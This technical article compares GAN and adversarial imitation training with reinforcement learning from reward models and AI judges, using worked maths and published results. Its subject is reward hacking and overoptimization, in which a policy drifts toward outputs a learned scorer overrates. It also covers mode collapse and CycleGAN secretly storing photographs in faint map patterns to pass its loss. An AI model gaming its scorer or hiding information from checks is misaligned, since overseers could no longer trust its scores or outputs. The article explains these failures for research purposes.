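# GANs and adversarial imitation learning as precedents for policies that game reward models and AI judges

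## The shared structure: a generator trained against a learned scorer

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained together on opposed goals. One network, the generator, produces outputs such as images. The other, the discriminator, receives both real examples and the generator's outputs and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the generator to raise that estimate for its outputs. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

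Large language models now go through a stage of training with a similar structure. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned higher rewards. No formula computes the reward for open-ended tasks such as conversation, so a second model supplies it. This may be a reward model, which learns from human or AI preferences to score outputs, or an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. The language model being trained is the generator, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning.

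In both cases the generator learns about quality only through a learned scorer, and learned scorers make errors. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting those errors instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. Researchers working on images and simulated robots met this problem years before anyone trained language models this way, and developed several remedies. How many of those remedies carry over to language models depends on how closely the setups match, and comparing their mathematics shows where they differ.

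### The GAN objective and its optimal discriminator

The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an output $x$ and returns a number between 0 and 1. A single objective serves both networks, which the discriminator maximizes and the generator minimizes:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

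The first term rises when the discriminator gives real examples (the positives) a high probability, and the second rises when it gives the generator's outputs (the negatives) a low one. Training alternates between a few updates of the discriminator and one of the generator, though Goodfellow and colleagues used one of each in their experiments on handwritten digits, faces and small photographs. They also recommended training the generator to maximize $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimizing $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Early in training, the discriminator can easily spot the generator's outputs, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat, so the generator learns little from it. Maximizing $\log D(G(z))$ gives much stronger gradients and has the same fixed point.

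Suppose now that the generator stays fixed and produces outputs with distribution $p_{\text{gen}}$. At any one output $x$, the discriminator's value contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x) \log D(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x) \log(1 - D(x))$$

to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x) = p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

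An output three times as common among the real examples as among the generated ones gets a value of 0.75. The logit of this value, meaning the logarithm of its odds, is

$$\log \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

The fraction on the right is the density ratio, the probability of an output under the target distribution divided by its probability under the generator. An ideal discriminator computes only this ratio, with no separate measure of quality, so a flawless image will score badly if the generator produces it too often.

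Substituting $D^*$ into the objective leaves the generator to minimize $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. So the game has one equilibrium, where the generator reproduces the target distribution exactly and the discriminator returns one half for every output. Anywhere else, the generator can still gain by moving probability from outputs it makes too often to outputs it makes too rarely.

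The proof that training reaches this point rests on the strong assumptions that the discriminator attains its optimum after every change to the generator and that the generator's distribution can move in any direction. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this condition as updating both players "directly in function space", which no real system does. Real training adjusts network weights, and the objective is then neither convex in the generator's weights nor concave in the discriminator's, so the classical convergence guarantees do not apply, as the survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few of the kinds of output in the target data. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the first paper that this was likely if the generator was trained too long without updating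 the discriminator.

In the extreme case where the discriminator never updates, the generator does best by placing all its probability on the outputs the discriminator scores highest. A lemma in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that any distribution confined to those outputs is optimal, including one that always produces the same output. Only the discriminator's continued learning pushes the generator towards the target distribution.

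### From examples to preferences

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applies the GAN setup to behavior instead of images. A discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from an agent's, and the agent trains by reinforcement learning on the discriminator's output. At the ideal solution, the agent visits the same situations and takes the same actions as the expert, with the same frequency.

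GANs and adversarial imitation learning both need examples of the desired output or behavior. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues studied tasks where people can recognize the right behavior but may be unable to demonstrate it, such as controlling a robot with a very non-human body. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's current behavior and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers while the agent trained to maximize the predicted reward. The agent needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the approach to text.

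Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the procedure that became usual for language models. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. They then sample two answers to each prompt, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model $r$ to the choices. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ at

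$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the other, training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

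Only differences enter this loss. Adding ten points to every answer to a given prompt changes nothing.

A reward model's loss resembles a discriminator's, since both fit a logistic classifier, but their scores mean different things. A discriminator's logit compares how often an output occurs in the data with how often the generator produces it. A reward model's score compares outputs with each other, regardless of how often the policy produces them. If a policy starts ending every answer with the same flattering sentence, an ideal discriminator's score for that sentence falls, while the reward model's score doesn't change.

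A language model can supply the preferences instead of people. *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced all human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments, and crowdworkers rated the resulting model at least as highly as one trained on human labels. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), reinforcement learning from AI feedback is now a major trend, largely because it costs much less than human feedback. Developers can also drop the reward model and use an AI judge's grade as the reward. The discussion below applies to any scorer that returns a number.

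### What a policy converges to under a KL penalty

A policy that simply maximizes its expected score ends by producing the single highest-scoring output every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect scorer, because the objective gives no credit for variety. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy $\pi$ moves from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

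$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. Collecting terms turns the whole expression into a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and another distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

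$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is smallest when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. A smaller $\beta$ gives the evidence more weight, even if the evidence is wrong.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is adequate (true quality 1), B is good (true quality 2), and C is worthless (true quality 0) but contains something the scorer overrates. The scorer gives them 1, 2 and 3 points, respectively. The reference model produces A 60% of the time, B 39% and C 1%. The formula gives the following optimal policies.

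| $\beta$ | A (adequate) | B (good) | C (overrated) | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% | 1.70 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 1.99 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% | 2.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.00 | 0.00 |

At first the training helps, because the scorer is right about A and B. Below a $\beta$ of roughly 0.5, the mean score keeps rising while true quality collapses, a stage called overoptimization. C overtakes B at a $\beta$ of about 0.27. If the reference model produced C only once in a million answers, C would still overtake B at about 0.08, because the penalty grows with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Only a probability of exactly zero would exclude C, and language models give some probability to practically any string.

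A GAN would treat C differently. Suppose C is one in a thousand target examples, and the generator has drifted to the distribution in the row for 0.25. The optimal discriminator then gives C a value of 0.001/(0.001 + 0.577), or about 0.2%, which pushes the generator to produce C less often.

Nobody computes $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers. Reinforcement learning instead moves the policy towards $\pi^*$ step by step. One widely used algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematical problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in *DeepSeekMath*) and scores each. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 become about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Every token (a word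 or piece of a word) in an answer receives that answer's value, and the update makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

The group average replaces a separate network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than those algorithms, because each answer's value depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. The method suits reward models, for which only the differences between scores are meaningful. But it treats an overrated answer the same as a good one. In the example above, C would appear at least once in nearly half of all groups of 64, and it would have the top score each time.

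### Formal links between the fields

The resemblance between these methods goes further than a shared diagram. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, considered a generator whose output probabilities $q(x)$ are easy to calculate, as a language model's are. They supplied that number to the discriminator and let it learn only the remaining part, a cost function $c$:

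$$D(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(x))}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c(x)) + q(x)}$$

Finn and colleagues proved that training this GAN is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from demonstrations the cost $c$ that the demonstrator was trying to keep low. That method is itself an energy-based model, which makes an output's probability proportional to $\exp(-c)$. The generator's loss is its average cost minus its entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. The best generator under that loss is $q \propto \exp(-c)$, which is the KL-penalized optimum with reward $-c$, $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference model. The two problems therefore have the same form for the generator, but the score arises differently. Finn and colleagues refit the cost against new samples throughout training until it accounts for the demonstrations, whereas a frozen reward model is not updated.

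Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, linked GANs to actor-critic methods, in which a policy (the actor) learns from a second network (the critic) that predicts reward. They imagined an environment that randomly shows either an image the actor has painted or a real one. The reward is 1 for a real image and 0 for the actor's, so nothing the actor paints can affect it. The critic still learns which image features predict reward, and the actor changes its images to include them. The reward does not rise, so the critic lowers the reward it predicts for images with those features. The two networks conflict because the actor has no true reward to gain.

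This limits the analogy. A language model's answers do differ in quality, and a change that raises the score may well be an improvement. A scorer that lowered the score after every such change would penalize improvements as well as exploitation.

### Four differences

GANs, imitation learning and language models differ in four ways that affect whether a remedy for one works in another. The table shows the usual arrangement in each, though most entries have exceptions.

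| | GAN | Adversarial imitation | Reward model or AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the scorer frozen or co-trained? | Co-trained | Co-trained | Usually frozen, sometimes retrained in rounds |
| Do samples of the desired output exist? | Yes | Yes, from an expert | Often only judgments of the policy's own outputs |
| What does the generator receive? | Gradients through the scorer | A number | A number |
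| Does a KL penalty hold it near a reference model? | No | No, though each update is small | Usually |

A frozen scorer stays fixed while the policy trains against it, whereas a co-trained scorer keeps learning from the policy's new outputs. Co-training is easy in a GAN because the training program can automatically label which images came from the generator. A reward model needs fresh judgments from people or another model. Christiano and colleagues collected them throughout training and reported that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. Fresh labels were easy to get there because a rule can check the answer to a mathematical problem. The older data act as a history buffer, which keeps the scorer from fitting only the newest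 outputs. Such a buffer does not always work. Pfau and Vinyals had tried one with GANs and could not obtain correct samples even for simple distributions.

Once a generator matches the samples of desired output, it has nothing more to gain against an ideal discriminator, so training has a stopping point. A reward model sets no such point, and the policy can always look for a higher score. But training to match samples also limits how good the generator's output can become. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should favor the rare high-quality code in its training data rather than reproduce programmers' common mistakes at their natural rate.

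Because pixel values vary continuously, the gradient of the discriminator's output shows a GAN's generator how to change each pixel. Text consists of discrete tokens, and the choice of a token has no derivative. The policy gets a single number for a finished answer and has to come across a scorer's error by chance before training can reinforce it. This should make policies slower than GAN generators at finding obscure errors. With groups of 64 answers, one that the reference model gives once in a million attempts would turn up in about one group in 16,000. That is rare for a single prompt, but much more likely to happen at some point in a long training run if the same trick works on many prompts.

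According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy among the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety. Some similar-looking constraints are weaker. Ho and Ermon limited how far each update could move the agent from its previous version, which slows the drift but doesn't limit the total. The iterative variant in *DeepSeekMath* makes the current policy the new reference at the start of each round, which likewise slows the drift across rounds without limiting the total. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty altogether for mathematical reasoning, where the reward comes from a rule-based verifier and not from a learned scorer. With a learned scorer, dropping the penalty sets $\beta$ to zero, and the optimal policy in the three-answer example is then to give answer C every time.

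## Mode collapse: satisfying the discriminator with a few kinds of output

Against a fixed discriminator, a GAN's generator does best by repeating the highest-scoring output. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) therefore describes each generator update in ordinary GAN training as a partial collapse towards one point. The next discriminator update counters this by lowering the score of whatever the generator now overproduces. The outputs may then spread out, or they may move together to a different region.

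### Cycling between two modes

Suppose that half of the target examples are of kind A and half of kind B, and that the generator produces only A. The formula for the optimal discriminator gives

$$D^*(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 1} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad D^*(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0} = 1$$

B now scores three times as high as A, so the generator switches to B. After training on the new outputs, the discriminator gives B a value of 1/3 and A a value of 1, and the generator switches back. This cycle repeats forever even though each network responds perfectly to the other, and the generator always misses half of the target.

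Smaller steps would help here. If the generator produced A 60% of the time, the discriminator would assign 0.45 to A and 0.56 to B, giving the generator a mild push towards B that disappears at an even split. But small steps do not guarantee convergence in general. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) gives a minimal counterexample in which one player adjusts $x$ to minimize $xy$ while the other adjusts $y$ to minimize $-xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but gradient descent circles it without getting any closer.

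Now suppose that the discriminator trains on an equal mix of the generator's past A and B outputs. Both kinds then get a value of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or one half, so a generator stuck on A gains nothing by jumping to B or by spreading out. It has an incentive to spread out only if some of the negatives come from its current output. If half of them do, and the generator produces only A, then three quarters of all negatives are A. The values become 0.4 for A and 0.67 for B. B still scores higher, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 1/3 and 1 when all the negatives come from the current generator.

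### The ring of Gaussians and unrolling

Metz and colleagues demonstrated the cycle on points in a plane. Their target data formed eight tight Gaussian clusters evenly spaced around a circle. An ordinary GAN kept moving around the ring from cluster to cluster without settling, and never put significant probability on more than one at a time. The same cycling later appeared in a language model trained against a learned critic.

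Their remedy, called unrolling, makes the generator's update take account of how the discriminator will respond. Before each generator update, the program simulates $K$ further discriminator updates and evaluates the generator against the discriminator that results. Let $f$ be the GAN objective, $\theta_G$ and $\theta_D$ the weights of the two networks, and $\theta_D^K$ the discriminator's weights after the simulated updates. The generator then follows the gradient

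$$\frac{\mathrm{d} f_K}{\mathrm{d} \theta_G} = \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_G} + \frac{\partial f(\theta_G, \theta_D^K)}{\partial \theta_D^K} \, \frac{\mathrm{d} \theta_D^K}{\mathrm{d} \theta_G}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the discriminator as fixed. The second term accounts for how the discriminator's weights would change if the generator changed. The real discriminator still receives its normal update afterwards.

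The two-mode example shows why this helps. Once the discriminator has fully responded, the objective that the generator minimizes is −0.95 whether it produces only A or only B, so switching between them gains nothing. An even split lowers the objective to −1.39. On the ring, a generator trained with ten unrolling steps quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

Some of this benefit came from using a more up-to-date discriminator. When Metz and colleagues removed the second term, results on the ring did not change, because the discriminator was already close to its optimum at every step. They then slowed the discriminator by updating the generator five times for every discriminator update. Training now needed five unrolling steps with the second term and ten without it. The second term also depends on derivatives through the generator's outputs. Text does not provide these,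 so a language model could not use the term directly, but its scorer can be kept up to date without them.

For a larger test, Metz and colleagues built images from three handwritten digits, one in each color channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 images from each trained generator and used a digit classifier to count how many combinations appeared. The table gives the average counts.

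| Size of discriminator relative to generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was weakest. With the half-size discriminator, a single unrolling step appeared to make the results worse, but they varied enough between runs that this may be chance. Metz and colleagues had to use small networks for this test because GANs of a reasonable size produced all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. Unrolling also requires a lot of computation, since the amount needed for each training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

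Mode collapse is easy to miss by eye. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, images from generators trained with and without unrolling looked equally good. Metz and colleagues searched for the input noise that made each generator's output most closely match particular training photographs. The generators trained with ten unrolling steps gave the best match for 61% of the photographs, and those trained without unrolling for less than 1%. Dropping modes can even make samples look better, because the generator can devote its capacity to the most common kinds of image.

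### Scoring outputs in batches

Salimans and colleagues traced collapse to the discriminator scoring each output separately. When the generator's outputs are already similar, the discriminator's gradients push all of them in nearly the same direction, and nothing pushes them apart. After a complete collapse, the discriminator learns to reject the one remaining output, but identical outputs receive identical gradients, so they all change in the same way and stay identical.

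Their solution, minibatch discrimination, lets the discriminator compare each output with the others in the same training batch. The discriminator computes a set of features for each output, transforms them with learned weights, and measures the distance $d$ between every pair. It converts each distance into a closeness $e^{-d}$, which is 1 for identical outputs and almost 0 for very different ones. For each output, it adds up the closeness to all the others and passes the sum to its next layer as an extra input. The discriminator can then give a batch of near-duplicates a low score even if every image is flawless.

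Salimans and colleagues used this method to generate handwritten digits. Human annotators correctly told them apart from real ones in only 52.4% of 2,000 votes, where guessing would give 50%. This test measures realism more than variety. The method did not work at all when the discriminator also served as a classifier learning from a few labeled examples. Training the generator to match the average features of real images worked much better for that purpose.

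A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect repetition across answers either, but a scorer that compared the answers within a GRPO group could.

### Discriminator forgetting

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) attributes cycling to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills while learning new ones. An ordinary discriminator trains only on the generator's latest outputs, so each change in the generator amounts to a new task.

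To measure the effect, they trained a GAN on handwritten digits and saved 70,000 of its outputs at regular intervals. They then trained a single new discriminator on the saved sets in order, without returning to earlier ones. Each time it moved to a new set, it became much worse at recognizing the previous set as fake. This test was harsher than real GAN training because the discriminator trained to convergence on each set, whereas in real training it does not converge on each version of the generator.

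Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, independently reached the same conclusion and observed forgetting during GAN training itself. On a ring of eight clusters, the discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generator's outputs from step 3,000 as real. Its scores rose with distance from the current outputs, whether or not real data lay in that direction. Almost all the outputs therefore moved in the same direction and stayed bunched together.

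Thanh-Tung and Tran name two causes: ordinary training uses no information from past outputs, and successive tasks can differ so much that learning one overwrites another. At step 100,000, the scores of their discriminator, trained on digits, fell along a chosen direction around every real image they plotted, but at step 200,000 the scores rose along that direction. Smoothness penalties on the discriminator made training steadier and the outputs more varied.

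The formula for the optimal discriminator distinguishes two situations that both papers call forgetting. In the two-mode example, the discriminator correctly gives B a value of 1 once the generator stops producing it, because every remaining example of B is real. A defect such as a smeared eye appears in neither the real images nor the generator's current ones. The formula then gives 0/0, so the training data don't constrain the discriminator's score, and the generator may be able to bring the defect back.

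### The history buffer and its alternatives

A history buffer deals with both situations by keeping old outputs among the negatives. Shrivastava, Pfister and colleagues (2016) used one in *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training*, where they trained a network to make computer-rendered images of eyes look like photographs. They reasoned that the discriminator should recognize as fake any image the network had generated during training. Half of the generated images in each discriminator batch came from the current network and half from a buffer of fixed size. After each iteration, new images replaced a random selection of the buffered ones.

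Without the buffer, the network produced severe artifacts, especially around the corners of the eyes. Shrivastava and colleagues then used the images to train a second network to estimate where a person was looking. Its average error was 12.2 degrees without the buffer and 7.8 degrees with it. These results are good evidence that a buffer stops old defects from returning, but weaker evidence that it prevents mode collapse, because training also penalized the first network for changing the rendered images too much, which already discouraged it from turning every input into the same picture.

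The buffer relies on a GAN automatically labeling every past output as fake. Some of a language model's past answers may be good, so each stored answer must be judged separately.

Storing old discriminators was a poor substitute for storing old outputs. On the ring of Gaussians, Metz and colleagues scored the generator with a group of recent discriminators, and training was no more stable. When they used snapshots spaced further apart, it became less stable. They suggest that each discriminator is accurate only in the regions where it trained, so a generator can exploit an old one outside those regions. New discriminators then overcompensate, and the system diverges.

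Liang and colleagues wanted a method without a buffer, which takes up memory and halves the number of current outputs in each batch. They used elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the discriminator weights that mattered most for recognizing earlier outputs. On the ring, they measured results with the Inception score, which reflects both quality and variety and would be about 7.9 for the real data. With the penalty, the average score over ten runs rose from 2.8 to 7.7, and training slowed from 88 to 74 iterations per second.

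The gains were smaller on real images. Liang and colleagues measured the Fréchet Inception distance between generated and real images on CIFAR-10, where lower is better. The penalty reduced it from 41.4 to 34.8 for DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, but only from 27.2 to 25.5 for a version that already had a smoothness constraint. When they added the penalty to a GAN that wrote image captions, the captions overlapped more with human-written ones but also more with each other, so improving the discriminator's memory made this generator's output less varied.

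*Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training* (2021) instead adds discriminator capacity when the generator's outputs present a new task. It also criticizes Thanh-Tung and Tran's proposals, such as giving real examples more weight, as simplistic.

### Why a finite discriminator accepts limited variety

Unrolling and history buffers address a game that fails to settle. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a generator can lack variety even when the game has settled and the discriminator can do no better. The optimal discriminator in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof can be any function at all. A real one is a network with a limited number of parameters, $p$, and it can detect only some of the differences between two distributions. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance between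 the target and the generator as the largest gap in average score that any discriminator of the given size can achieve:

$$d(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{gen}}) = \max_{D} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[D(x)] \Big|$$

Consider a generator that produces only $m$ different images, drawn at random from the target distribution, each equally often. For any one discriminator, the average score over these images differs from the average over the whole target by roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, as in an opinion poll. About $1/\epsilon^2$ images therefore bring the gap below a small number $\epsilon$. The generator has to pass every discriminator of the given size, not just one. The number of meaningfully different discriminators grows exponentially with $p$, which multiplies the required number of images by about $p$. Up to constants and logarithms, the gap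 is below $\epsilon$ for all of them once

$$m \gtrsim \frac{p}{\epsilon^2}$$

For a discriminator with a million parameters and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, this comes to around 100 million images, far fewer than the number of possible human faces. More real training data would not help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. A history buffer would not help either, because no discriminator of that size could use it to tell the two distributions apart. A discriminator that compares outputs in batches falls outside the theorem and could detect the repetition, but with 100 million equally likely images, each batch would need around 10,000 images to have a good chance of containing a duplicate.

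Arora and colleagues proved that such a generator exists, but left the question of whether training will find one to experiment.

### Counting a generator's outputs with the birthday paradox

Nobody can look through millions of generated images to count the different ones. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated the number from how soon duplicates appear. In a group of only 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, a sample of about $\sqrt{N}$ from $N$ equally likely outcomes will probably contain a repeat. Their test has four steps:

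1. Draw a sample of $s$ images from the generator.
2. Use an automatic measure of similarity to find the 20 or so closest pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples. If duplicates turn up at least half the time, estimate that the generator has about $s^2$ different outputs.

The estimate is rough. If all outputs are equally likely, a 50% chance of a duplicate in a sample of 400 implies about 115,000 distinct outputs, not 160,000. One very common image can also skew the result. If a generator produces the same picture 10% of the time, a sample of 20 will probably contain a duplicate even if the other 90% of its outputs are all different. Arora and Zhang reply that such an imbalance would itself be a failure of training.

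They applied the test to GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For DCGAN, a sample of about 400 was enough to find duplicates, giving an estimate of 160,000 different faces, fewer than the number of training photographs. A mixture of three generators did no better. Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI), a variant that also trains a network to map images back to noise, needed a sample of 1,000, giving an estimate of about a million faces. The duplicates did not closely match any training photograph, so the generators had not simply memorized the data.

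Arora and Zhang tested the GAN that produced the best CIFAR-10 images at the time, examining each category separately. Duplicates appeared in samples of only 50 images for cars and frogs, and 500 for airplanes, birds, deer and ships. Squaring these sample sizes gives estimates of 2,500 to 250,000 different images per category.

To test whether variety depends on the discriminator, Arora and Zhang trained several DCGANs that differed only in discriminator size. Variety grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before leveling off. This agrees with the theorem, though they call it a crude first test. They could not run the birthday test on variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator that trains without a discriminator, because the images were too blurry to compare. So the experiment shows that these GANs had limited variety, but not that other methods of the time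 had more.

ALI's better result suggested that its extra network might prevent mode collapse. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), a later version of Arora and Zhang's work extended the theorem to this design, showing that its objective can also come close to its optimum with few different outputs.

### Mode collapse in GANs of 2025 and 2026

The limited-support theorem applies to any discriminator of finite size that scores outputs one at a time, including current ones. A larger discriminator only raises the number of different outputs a generator needs to satisfy it. The birthday-test figures describe particular networks from 2017 and earlier, and newer networks may produce much more varied output.

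GANs have become better at covering distinct modes. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) tested its redesigned GAN on the 1,000 combinations of digits, and the GAN produced all of them in nearly equal proportions. Most of the GANs in the same comparison missed some, including DCGAN, which found 99, and StyleGAN2, a well-known image generator, which found 940. But these counts depend heavily on the exact networks, since Metz and colleagues had already reached 1,000 with ordinary GANs in 2016. The benchmark also requires little variety, because a generator that produced only one image for each combination would get a perfect score.

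*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) examines this second kind of failure, in which a generator reaches every mode but loses the variation within each. Many noise inputs then produce the same or nearly the same output, and counting modes does not detect the problem.

GANs still miss whole modes outside standard image benchmarks. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training, despite years of work on stabilizing it. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)* (2025) measured mode collapse in GANs that generate electricity-use data for eleven appliances. Seven existing GANs reproduced between 3% and 51% of the recurring patterns in the data. A new model that sorted the data into similar groups before adversarial training reached 61%. Several of the older GANs did well on measures of power level, because a generator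 that produces only one operating state can get the amount of power right.

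## Outputs that pass the test by hidden or meaningless signals

A collapsed generator can produce outputs that look fine one at a time but are too alike. In the two image cases below, the individual outputs were flawed, with different causes and remedies in each case. CycleGAN, a system that translates images from one kind to another, met its training criterion by storing data in patterns too faint for people to notice. Images of random noise could get a nearly perfect Inception Score, once the most widely used measure of image generators.

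### CycleGAN's two losses

A developer may have thousands of aerial photographs and thousands of street maps, but no pairs that show the same place. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN for this situation. One generator, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and another, $G$, turns a map $y$ into a photograph. Each kind of image has its own discriminator.

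The discriminators alone do not constrain the translation enough, because $F$ could satisfy the map discriminator with a realistic map of the wrong place. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss. It translates each image to the other kind and back, and measures how far the result is from the original:

$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

The hope was that $G$ could recover a photograph only if the map showed the right streets and buildings.

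### A photograph stored in a map

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They gave it a new photograph that included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed that area as solid gray, yet the photograph reconstructed from that map had every dot in place. Nearly every photograph they tried gave a similar result. When they increased the local contrast of a generated map, they saw a fine-grained pattern that did not appear in a real map given the same treatment.

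To find out how much $G$ relied on this pattern, they disturbed the map before reconstruction. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighboring pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the fine pattern, not in the shapes a person would recognize as a map.

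They also pasted a tree in two different places on a grass field in the photograph and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstructed photograph contained both trees. Each change extended far beyond the tree's location, and adding it to a different map did not reliably produce a tree. The changes therefore encoded the trees in a way that depended on the rest of the image.

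### Why neither loss penalized the pattern

The cycle-consistency loss rewarded the pattern. Many photographs fit the same map, since a map doesn't show roof colors or individual trees. Without hidden data, $G$ would have to guess these details, and each wrong guess would raise the loss. The loss depends only on the final photograph, so it is the same whether $G$ gets its information from an invisible pattern or from the streets drawn on the map.

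$G$ was also learning to read the code. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to find small changes to a map that would make $G$ output any photograph they chose. As training went on, smaller changes were enough. They describe $G$ as cooperating in an adversarial attack on itself. (An adversarial attack is a small change to a network's input that produces a large, chosen change in its output.)

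The map discriminator received only the map, not the photograph, so it could not check whether the two matched. It could still have penalized the pattern, because real maps lacked it, but it either did not learn to detect the pattern or penalized it too weakly to outweigh the gain in reconstruction.

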